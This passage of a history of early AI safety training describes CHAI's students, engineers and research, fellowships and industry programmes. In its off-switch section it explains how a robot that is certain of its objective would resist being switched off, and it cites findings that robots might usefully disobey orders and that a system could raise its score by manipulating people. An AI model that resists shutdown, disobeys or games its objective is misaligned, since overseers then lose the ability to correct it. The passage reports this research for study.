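Only the two postdocs, 7 per cent of the group, had doctorates when they joined, compared with at least 50 per cent of the researchers on DeepMind's grid-world paper. The centre took people several years earlier in their careers, while DeepMind could wait until they had finished their doctorates, so the lower share does not imply lower standards. Gates, in computational cognitive science, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, in machine ethics, were the only students with a listed field outside engineering and computing. Russell supervised or co-supervised at least 14 of the 26 students, so his departure would have seriously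 disrupted the centre.

Eight of the 28 had moved on by the end of 2021.

| Person | Years at Berkeley | Highest degree on arrival | Supervisors | First job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Bachelor's | Unknown; came from Shankar Sastry's laboratory | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 or 2019 | Unknown | Unknown; worked with Dragan and Griffiths | Research scientist, Waymo |
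| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Master's | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Research scientist, Facebook (planned) |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Unknown | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Research scientist, DeepMind |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Bachelor's | Abbeel, Russell | Researcher or engineer, Cruise |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Unknown | Griffiths | Postdoc, Stanford |
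| Karthika Mohan | 2017–2021 (postdoc) | Doctorate | Russell | Assistant professor, Oregon State |

Four went to companies and four to universities. Two of the four who went to companies planned to stay only about a year. Fisac became an assistant professor at Princeton, in summer 2020 according to CHAI (2020) or in July 2021 according to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022). Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about AI systems with the wrong objectives.

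Only Shah went straight to one of the company safety teams. Waymo and Cruise made self-driving cars, which also raise safety concerns, but mostly of a different kind.

These eight are also weak evidence that the centre could attract people. Five had started their doctorates before it existed, and Kurutach and Gates, who started in 2016, almost certainly applied before Berkeley announced it. Only Mohan definitely arrived after the launch. Sadigh's connection was especially loose. She collaborated with Dragan but belonged to another laboratory, and she left within about a year of the launch. Russell still listed her first among the centre's alumni, a list that also included people who had trained with its professors. The students who could have chosen Berkeley because of the centre, such as Gleave and Smitha Milli, started in 2017 and finished in 2022 or later.

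### Not enough engineers

A doctoral student has to produce a thesis and publish papers, so writing a reliable simulator does little for the student's career, even though it may help ten other people. OpenAI could give that job to someone like Tom Brown, but a professor usually has to ask a student or do without.

After hearing from professors and students, Open Philanthropy concluded that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) "could make more progress with more engineering support". It gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) $250,000 to hire machine-learning research engineers for the centre, temporarily or permanently. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the award to January 2019 in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*. The grant was smaller than AI Impacts' estimate of the annual cost of one company researcher.

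The centre lists two research engineers from this period, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, both from 2018 to 2021. Wild had a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in analytics, and had trained neural networks to detect malware at a security company. Wang had studied at Berkeley and first came to the centre as an intern. Both started before the grant, and it is unclear whether it paid for them, someone else or both. The grant led to further support. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $705,000 over two years, including one year of funding for machine-learning researchers BERI had hired.

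The engineers contributed to research. Wild co-wrote *Adversarial Policies* (2020) with Gleave, Dennis, Russell and two others. The paper showed that a simulated player could make its opponent fail by moving in ways that looked almost random, although the opponent had seemed robust in other tests. Wang and Wild also co-wrote a 2021 study of how agents learn to imitate people.

Both engineers left in 2021. According to CHAI (2021), Wild went to Google Research and Wang to a master's course in Zurich. The centre could hire engineers on a short grant but could not offer them the long career a company could. Wang also needed another degree if he wanted to become a scientist.

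### A reward that only the person knows

The centre's best-known early idea was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced it in 2016. In CIRL a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the robot. The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\theta$ represents what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with a range of possibilities for it and learns from what the person does.

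Older methods also inferred a goal from behaviour, but usually assumed that the person acted as though nobody was watching. In CIRL the person has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose a café owner values a coffee at 0.51 and a tea at 0.49. After watching her make two drinks, a robot makes either 90 drinks of one kind or 50 of each.

If she thinks only about her own two drinks, she makes two coffees, which are worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers coffee and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her own drinks are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she hardly cares which she gets. It makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51, so the best demonstration for the robot differs from what she would have done alone.

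Students could build on this idea by looking for faster ways to solve the game, replacing the perfectly rational person with a realistic one, or letting the person be uncertain too. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues had the robot treat its designers' reward as evidence about what they wanted, reliable mainly in the situations they had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the robot would then be cautious instead of following the reward literally.

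The centre sent most of its papers to the leading mainstream conferences on AI and robotics because Russell wanted the whole field to adopt the approach. This also helped students' careers, since publishing there gave them a record that any computer science department could judge, whether or not its professors cared about safety.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four authors, used this uncertainty to explain why a robot might let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan whose value to the person is $U$, which the robot does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off and get 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows $U$ will allow the plan if $U$ is positive and press the switch otherwise, so the value of waiting is

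$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Waiting is never worse, because the person blocks the plan exactly when it would do harm.

For example, suppose a robot can book a holiday for its owner. A holiday she likes is worth 10 and one she dislikes is worth −10. The table shows the expected value of each choice, first if she always judges the booking correctly and then if she makes a mistake one time in five. Switching itself off is always worth 0.

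| Robot's confidence that she will like it | Book at once | Wait, owner always right | Wait, owner wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

When the robot is 60 per cent confident, asking the owner raises the value from 2 to 6. When it is 100 per cent confident, it gains nothing by asking even an owner who never makes mistakes, and it does better to book at once if the owner sometimes makes them. With these stakes, the robot should wait whenever the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the owner is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the robot should wait only if it is less than 80 per cent confident.

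Orseau and Armstrong had dealt with the same problem at DeepMind by making an agent learn as though nobody would interrupt it again. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch because it can learn from the person's decision.

This reason disappears when the robot is certain, even if it is wrong. If its initial assumptions leave out what people really want, more evidence can make it confident in the wrong answer, and it will then resist. Russell acknowledged this weakness and claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and her colleagues also found that a robot that understands people's interests better than their instructions express them can do more good by sometimes disobeying. Companies that want efficient robots may therefore have a reason to build ones that ignore some orders.

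### An experiment with two cooks

All of this assumes the robot has a reasonable model of the person. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Micah Carroll, Shah and five others, tested what happens when an agent has the wrong model of its partner.

The researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it in a dish to a serving counter. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks easily get in each other's way.

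Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. This often works very well in games like chess, where an agent that expects a perfect opponent is safe against a weaker one. It can fail in cooperative games. For example, two agents that train together in a narrow circular corridor might both learn to walk clockwise, and a person walking the other way would then block either agent's path.

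The researchers trained other agents to play with a model of a person. They made this model by recording people playing together and training a network to copy their moves. To keep the test fair, they used some of the recordings for the training partner and the rest for a separate test model.

The agents trained with other agents scored very well together, but when they played with the model of a person, they did much worse than the agents trained for such a partner. A user study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents that had learned about people seemed to do better mainly because they adapted to their partner's actions.

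The weaker result with real people matters because a network that copies recorded moves is a crude substitute for a person, who can learn the agent's habits during the game. The experiment is still good evidence that an agent can look excellent when tested with agents like itself but be a poor partner for people.

Carroll had only a bachelor's degree in statistics when the paper came out, and started his doctorate under Dragan and Russell in autumn 2020. The project therefore also served as a long trial, much like Olah's internship at Google, though Carroll still had to gain admission to the doctoral program.

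### How empirical was the centre?

The center was less empirical than OpenAI's safety team. Russell's 2020 report lists 14 main outputs, including three books and a long survey of research directions. Of the other ten, five are mainly mathematical, including CIRL and the off-switch game. Three clearly include experiments. One has experiments with people, one has experiments on what happens when a robot has the wrong model of a person, and the third is *Adversarial Policies*. The remaining two propose ways to infer what people want from incomplete evidence.

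The centre's later papers, from 2020 and 2021, include several new test environments for agents that learn by imitation or from people's preferences. But most of its experiments still used small simulated worlds, while OpenAI was training language models on human feedback. Part of the reason was probably money, since OpenAI's research on summaries needed engineers, paid judges and far more computing power than training an agent on a simulated task such as making soup.

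Russell also had a principled reason for doing so much theory. He wanted to replace the approach of giving machines a fixed objective, and experiments on existing systems cannot show what should replace it. The centre therefore suited students who liked both proofs and programming, and probably appealed less to people who wanted to work on the largest models.

### Growth, and graduates for other groups

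In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed the launch grant with a much larger one for research and student training, which it now lists as $11,955,246 over five years. That is about $2.4 million a year, roughly twice the original rate but about a third of the $7 million Russell had once thought the centre could spend.

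The figure includes a change made in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at just over $17.1 million by June 2022. If that total covers only the three grants to the university, the renewal was originally about $600,000 smaller. The next largest donor listed there, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given nearly $780,000, so the centre depended heavily on one funder as well as on one professor.

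Extra funding did not quickly increase the number of researchers. In the 18 months to December 2021, the centre gained eight graduate students and a postdoc but lost five students who had finished their doctorates, a postdoc and both engineers, for a net gain of one person. Russell counted six departing students, but one of them, Mohan, was the postdoc. His report also repeated the 2020 headcount word for word, so readers cannot tell from it how large the centre had become.

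It was much easier to add affiliates, who already had jobs elsewhere. Eight joined in those 18 months. The annual workshop also grew, from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. These were self-reports from people the centre had selected partly for their interest in safety, but the workshop could influence their work without anyone first having to finish a thesis.

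Training doctoral students was too slow for a company that needed ten safety researchers within a year. A company also had no reason to spend six years training a student who might then work for a competitor, but Open Philanthropy was paying Berkeley to provide that training. Most of the results came after 2021. Of the 26 doctoral students, CHAI now lists three at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI. Five more work at AI safety non-profits, some of which they founded, and three are professors who can train students of their own. Ten are still listed as doctoral students, including some who started in 2019, so the page is probably out of date in places and more of them may have moved on.

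## Other university groups and the students they trained

Most universities had nothing like Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). A student who wanted to work on AI safety had to find the one interested professor or choose a topic that any machine-learning professor would accept. This arrangement produced some good experiments, and Open Philanthropy funded several of the people involved.

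### One professor and a few students

Percy Liang, a machine-learning professor at Stanford, received a first grant of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy in March 2017. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the money gave him time to work out a larger grant with the funder. That grant, of $1,337,600, supported Liang and three graduate students from July 2017 to July 2021. This was about $334,000 a year, only slightly more than AI Impacts' estimate of what one researcher cost a company. Open Philanthropy hoped for technical progress, a supply of younger researchers, and a better-established field. It later gave Liang's research another $1.5 million over three years.

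One of Liang's students, Aditi Raghunathan, worked on making machine-learning systems provably reliable when someone is trying to fool them. In 2018 she, Liang and Jacob Steinhardt published a method for training a small network to read handwritten digits and for proving a limit on how often any attack of a given strength could fool it.

Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was a student at Stanford when it came out. By December 2019 he was a professor at Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a grant of $1,111,000 over three years for students there to work on robustness, on learning people's values and on combining different people's preferences. By spring 2021 he was co-supervising at least three doctoral students: Dan Hendrycks, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan.

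The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Jan Leike was briefly a postdoc, was known mainly for philosophy, but Owain Evans ran machine-learning projects there. For *Trial without Error* (2017), he and three colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block its disastrous moves. A second program then learned to block moves as the person did, so the person could stop watching.

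David Krueger began working on AI safety as a doctoral student in Montreal. In 2020 he, Tegan Maharaj and Leike studied whether a learning system would raise its score by changing the people it made predictions about rather than by predicting better. He became a professor at Cambridge in 2021. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student, started at MIT that July. Both started too late to take a new student through a doctorate by the end of 2021, so their groups supplied no PhD graduates to the early company teams.

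### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks did some of his most influential work before he began his doctorate. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* describes him as a second-year student with a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago, so he probably started at Berkeley in 2018. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports research he did at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, when he may well have been an undergraduate.

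An ordinary classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object will assign any picture to one of the ten, even if the picture shows something else. In the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether the network's own output gives any sign that a picture is "out-of-distribution", meaning outside the kinds it has learned.

For each class $k$, the network calculates a score $z_k$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

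$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 67 per cent. Raising its score from 2 to 4 increases this to 94 per cent. Networks easily produce high probabilities because the exponential grows so fast. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top prediction had an average probability of 91 per cent.

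So the probability is a bad measure of confidence. But real digits usually got an even higher probability, and that difference is enough for a detector. The method flags an input if its largest probability falls below some threshold, and it needs no further training.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so that they didn't have to pick a threshold. Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.90 and 0.60. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, or 83 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. This measure is usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

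They tried the detector on pictures, text and speech. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar input | AUROC | Average top probability on unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
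| Messages from 15 newsgroups | Messages from 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Blogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The same score also identified many of a network's mistakes on familiar inputs. When the network sorted photographs into ten classes, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 93 per cent of the time, although the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 80 per cent.

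The detector did worst on the blogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fairly pointed out that these were unusually close to the training text, but inputs like these matter most for safety, because people can often see that a picture is pure noise but are much more likely to miss an input that looks normal and is slightly wrong.

The paper therefore included a second method that did better on some tasks. It added one part to the network to reconstruct the input and another to tell clean examples from deliberately corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on a speech network whose error rate hardly changed when they added background noise, so the top probability was little help in detecting the noise. With the added parts, the average AUROC over nine tests rose from 80 to 97 per cent. Those parts had trained only on artificial noise, but they also detected recordings mixed with airport and restaurant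 sounds.

All this ran on a few graphics cards donated by Nvidia. The digit network had three layers of 256 neurons. OpenAI's later work on summaries needed far more computing power than most students could get. A student could compete by picking a neglected problem, giving it a simple reference method and a set of tests, and inviting others to do better.

Many people tried to improve on the 2016 baseline. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method called ODIN and reported large gains. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under the same rules and found that none was best everywhere. Their results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, include 18 other methods that, like the baseline, only add a score to a finished classifier. Fourteen of them beat the baseline at detecting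 very different pictures, but only six, not including ODIN, beat it on the harder pictures. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for images of plant disease, still uses the 2016 baseline as its reference point.

At Berkeley, Hendrycks also studied whether language models can predict people's moral judgements, a question fewer machine-learning researchers were asking. With Collin Burns, Steinhardt and four others, he wrote *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the ETHICS dataset for testing this. According to the acknowledgements, Hendrycks had fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the dataset, and a second National Science Foundation award supported the research.

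### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy began this fellowship in 2018 to fund doctoral students directly. *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (UCSB GradPost, 2020) lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year for research costs, and tuition and fees through the fifth year of the doctorate. Students could be in any country and work on any topic in AI. The following year's call, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), also welcomed students who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community.

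Open Philanthropy says in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* that it chose the fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research.

| Award date | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| May 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
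| May 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| April 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1,300,000 |
| April 2022 | Unknown | 11 | $1,840,000 |

The totals are estimates because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. The sources also sometimes disagree. For 2018, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000. For 2021, Open Philanthropy reported four fellows and $1 million but described five people. The table uses Good Ventures' figures for that year, and these would make sense if Open Philanthropy had added someone late.

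Up to 2021, fewer than 3 per cent of applications to the Open Phil AI Fellowship succeeded. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI risk, but not all the fellows it funded were safety researchers. It published a short biography of each of the 30 fellows in the first four classes, and only five of these mention safety or alignment with human values: those of Hendrycks, Burns, Felix Berkenkamp, Siddharth Karamcheti and CHAI's Smitha Milli. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Milli as trying to make systems "more value-aligned".

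Two more fellows wanted machines to infer people's preferences or values, and another ten worked on robustness, reliability or interpretability. The share working on safety was 17 per cent on a strict count that excludes these twelve, and 57 per cent on a generous count that includes them. The remaining fellows included Noam Brown, who had built a poker program that beat top players, and Cody Coleman, who was trying to make machine learning cheaper.

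This did not surprise Open Philanthropy. Catherine, a member of its technical AI staff, wrote in a forum comment that the fellows were mostly not early-career safety researchers. (She was probably Catherine Olsson, formerly of OpenAI, who helped investigate the 2020 awards.) Open Philanthropy did fund some students specifically to enlarge the field. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 for two of them, and Good Ventures called this an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified" researchers. The Future of Life Institute later set up a fellowship with a similar stipend but a much narrower purpose. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* says it is for students who plan to work on existential safety, or who already do and lack funding.

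Biographies written at the start of a fellowship may not show who will later work on safety. Ethan Perez's entry does not mention safety, though he wanted to train systems to answer questions that people cannot, which is close to the problem of scalable oversight. He later led safety research at Anthropic. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Burns worked on alignment at OpenAI. At least three of the 30 therefore went on to work on safety, and probably many more did. Others did different work, such as Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models.

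### Supervisors, publications and job offers

Even a student with their own funding needs a supervisor who can judge the research. Such a supervisor is easier to find when the project resembles ordinary machine learning. Kevin Gimpel, Hendrycks's co-author in 2016, worked on language processing, and one of the paper's test sets consisted of tweets he had helped to label. He could tell whether a detector worked without being an expert on AI risk. A student who wanted to study how a much more capable system might behave would have found it harder to get useful advice.

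The need to publish pushes students in the same direction, because reviewers can easily judge a better score on a familiar test. It can also encourage bad habits. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that several earlier papers had adjusted their detectors on the same images they used to test them, which makes a method look better than it is. Some of this may be carelessness, but a student who needs a publication also has a reason not to look hard for the mistake.

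At least eight of the 30 fellows had already worked or spent time at a company's AI laboratory when Open Philanthropy selected them. Chris Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind while still a doctoral student at Oxford, and Perez had a supervisor at Facebook. Daniel Ziegler left his doctorate early and later joined OpenAI. Leaving early could be a sensible choice for the student, but the professor lost someone who had just become useful and could have helped train the next student.

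Companies also had the computers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a $2,587,634 grant in May 2025 for Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing power, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to pay for his students.

### Safety research, or a new label?

Many university groups worked on adversarial examples, robustness or interpretability without thinking of it as safety research. Once safety had money and prestige, it became easy to describe their earlier work as safety research, and sometimes the funder did so. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for research on machine-learning security by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr, partly because it thought such work could help ensure that models do the right thing. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it is little evidence of why Boneh and Tramèr chose the subject.

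Something the researchers wrote at the time would be better evidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* within months of its publication and wrote that estimating when a model is wrong is ["of great concern to AI Safety"](#). But they also gave medical diagnosis as a reason, and a sentence about safety is easy to add to an introduction. A project that an ordinary machine-learning group probably would not have chosen is more convincing evidence. ETHICS is a fairly good example, whereas almost any group could have built an image detector.

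Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley received $1,450,016 for a four-year safety project with four graduate students, but Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* says that each professor would spend only about 20 per cent of their time on it. Counting everyone in their laboratories as a safety researcher would therefore be misleading. Liang's grant likewise covered only three of his students.

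Steinhardt's group has a stronger claim to being counted as a safety group. In a grant for running the laboratory, Open Philanthropy described it as specialising in how to align machine-learning systems. That description probably fits the group's first year too, because the 2019 grant already named value learning as a subject for his students, and he had helped write *Concrete Problems* in 2016.

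A roster should therefore count people as safety researchers only from the date a document first shows them doing the work. Counting all 30 Open Philanthropy fellows from the day of their award would give six times the strict count.

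## Training newcomers: residencies, scholar programmes and internships

By 2018 the safety teams wanted engineers sooner than universities could train them. Some people without a doctorate in machine learning joined the early teams through an internship or a paid training programme, while others taught themselves and applied for an ordinary job. The programmes mostly taught machine learning in general, so someone could enter a laboratory through one and not work with its safety team.

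### Counting OpenAI's interns

For summer 2019, OpenAI offered three-month internships to people in the final year of a doctorate or an undergraduate degree. Applicants had to be able to start work within a year of finishing the internship, which suggests that OpenAI was looking for future staff. It wanted first-author papers, contributions to open-source machine-learning software and strong engineering skills. The internship description does not give the pay or the number of places.

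OpenAI was already hiring its interns as staff in 2016. In January 2017, Brockman named seven former interns who had joined full time: Peter Chen, Paul Christiano, Prafulla Dhariwal, Rocky Duan, Jonathan Ho, Rein Houthooft and Catherine Olsson. They made up 16 per cent of OpenAI's 45 staff. Of these, Christiano and Olsson matter for the history of safety teams. Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI until about the beginning of 2021, and Olsson later worked on robustness at Google Brain.

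The January list includes seven interns who got jobs but not the total number of interns, so it does not show what share were hired. In August 2016, OpenAI had named five people who were working there for a limited period, and only one of them, Olsson, was on the January list. If the other four count as interns, there were at least 11 interns, and at most 64 per cent of them got a job.

Even that limit is doubtful. Three of the four were still doctoral students, and the fourth, Igor Mordatch, was due to become a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so the four may not have wanted permanent jobs. Mordatch also helped run a training programme at OpenAI in 2018, so someone missing from the January list could still come back.

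### Fellows and Scholars

The programme Mordatch helped run was for people who wanted to do AI research but had no formal background in it. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) described it as a six-month apprenticeship with up to six places. Fellows spent two months on a set curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the project with a mentor. OpenAI paid them about as much as a selective software internship in the San Francisco Bay Area would. Applicants needed past projects or evidence of serious self-study, and those who could stay on full time had priority.

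Hall (2018) reported in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that OpenAI was hiring "a number" of its first six fellows. The six included Sam McCandlish, a physicist who later joined the safety team and studied scaling. OpenAI then hired all six fellows from the second class (OpenAI, 2019). This is a true conversion rate, which the intern list cannot give, but it covers only six people, whom OpenAI had chosen partly because they could stay.

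OpenAI described the fellows as machine-learning beginners, but some were already experts in other fields, such as theoretical physics or bioengineering. The call for applications listed generative models, robotics and multi-agent systems as example topics, but not safety.

OpenAI (2018) set up the Scholars programme for people from groups under-represented in science and engineering. It recognised that many people with families could not simply move to the Bay Area, so scholars could study from anywhere in a US time zone if they were allowed to work in the US. They had to be able to program in Python and understand two introductory articles on calculus and linear algebra, but they did not need machine learning experience.

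OpenAI gave each scholar in its first class $7,500 a month for three months, $25,000 in cloud-computing credits, and a mentor for at least an hour a week. In return, the scholars wrote a weekly blog post and released a finished project. OpenAI selected them for technical skill, motivation and communication, and for how much the grant would help them do what they otherwise could not.

OpenAI accepted about 1 in 88 applicants, with more than 700 applications for eight places, and a year later about 1 in 69, choosing eight people from 550 (OpenAI, 2019). Even Open Philanthropy's 2019 doctoral fellowship was easier to get, with eight places for just over 175 applicants.

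OpenAI's first class of scholars included a former professional ballerina, a Navajo painter who wrote software, and a pianist with a physics degree who had studied medicine. According to OpenAI, all eight finished a project and went on to work or teach in machine learning. Geoffrey Irving of the safety team mentored one of them, Dolapo Martins, but she planned to attend graduate school for computer science and linguistics. None of the eight is known to have joined a safety team. OpenAI's main aim was to make the whole field more diverse, though it also hoped to hire some scholars and later did.

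In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, iconix (2018), a member of the first class, thought OpenAI could have done more to prepare scholars for the job market. Iconix also regretted skipping tests for the code to keep up with the fast pace, and at first setting aside no data for checking the model, for fear of having too little left to train on. The programme lasted three months, which is not long to learn a new subject and finish a project in it. By autumn 2020, OpenAI had extended it to six months and raised the stipend to $10,000 a month, which took the total from $22,500 to $60,000.

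### Google, DeepMind and Berkeley

Google Brain's residency was the best-known programme for people who wanted research experience without a doctorate, and Jan Leike considered it a substitute for a doctorate. Olsson's 2018 guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, also mentions one-year residencies or fellowships at OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft, although OpenAI's Fellows programme lasted only six months. The guide does not give their pay or number of places.

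DeepMind's safety team took interns who were early in a doctorate, so its internships were little use to people who had left university. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was more flexible. Steven Wang started there as an intern and became a research engineer in 2018 without a doctorate.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Places | Who could apply | Known moves into safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
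| OpenAI internship (2019 terms) | 3 months | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | People in the last year of a degree | Christiano and, later, Olsson (both interns in 2016) |
| OpenAI Fellows (2018) | 6 months | As for a selective software internship | 6 per class | Newcomers with projects or self-study behind them | McCandlish |
| OpenAI Scholars (2018) | 3 months | $7,500 a month | 8 | Programmers from under-represented groups | None |
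| Google Brain Residency | 1 year | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| DeepMind internship | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Doctoral students, for the safety team | Possibly Tom Everitt |
| Berkeley centre's internship | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Wang |

### Catherine Olsson leaves neuroscience

Olsson graduated from MIT in 2013 with degrees in computer science and in brain and cognitive science, and started a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that she had a good project in a good laboratory and could not work out why she was unhappy. She later blamed working mostly alone, waiting a long time for results and having no particular question she wanted to answer. She left after three years with a master's degree.

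In spring 2016, she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder she knew slightly from MIT, to ask about jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial task to do in her afternoons and evenings: writing an interface for a tool it had built. The August announcement credits her with an interface for Gym, OpenAI's collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Her interface let people use Gym from other programming languages and soon had users in four of them.

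The trial went well, and Olsson moved to San Francisco without a firm offer, expecting to find something else there if OpenAI did not hire her. By August she was working at OpenAI temporarily, and by January 2017 she had a full-time job.

At OpenAI, Olsson did software engineering rather than safety research. She worked on Universe, the troubled project that connected agents to thousands of games, and then on the team building an agent for the computer game Dota 2. That agent trained by playing against itself, so it was always evenly matched and its results did not show whether it was improving. She helped build a system that saved old versions of the agent and measured how often newer ones beat them.

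She then joined Ian Goodfellow's group at Google Brain, which worked on inputs that fool neural networks. She hardly knew TensorFlow, the software she needed, but she had used a similar tool and learned the rest on the job. According to *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine 2019), she moved to Open Philanthropy in January 2019 to work on risks from advanced AI, and was soon interviewing applicants for its doctoral fellowship.

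By 2019 Olsson had worked at two leading laboratories without belonging to a team with "safety" in its name. She thought people who looked only for such teams would miss useful work and good mentors. In 2018 she said her technical work had not yet had much effect on safety and that she regarded it as preparation.

### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Before he started preparing for OpenAI, Daniel Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT, where he had helped to prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford had also admitted him to a doctorate in machine learning, even though he had almost no experience in the subject.

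He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of machine learning to catch up on, had no safety project in mind that he thought would make a real difference, and had a health scare that turned out to be a false alarm. After a couple of months of small projects, one of them for the Berkeley centre, he decided to look for a job as a research engineer.

He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list of key papers on deep reinforcement learning by Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team, and told him to read them and implement some. Ziegler then studied full time for about six weeks with a housemate, sometimes for 12 hours a day. 80,000 Hours describes what they did:

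1. They read 20 to 30 of the roughly 50 papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it.
2. They wrote their own versions of several standard algorithms, including deep Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, and PPO, which directly adjusts how likely the agent is to choose each action. Each took 2 to 10 days, with some overlap.
3. They tested each algorithm on an easy task first and then on harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout.
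4. When an agent did badly, they read through the code and took measurements to find the bug before adjusting any settings.
5. They kept working on PPO until it came close to the results of OpenAI's own public version.

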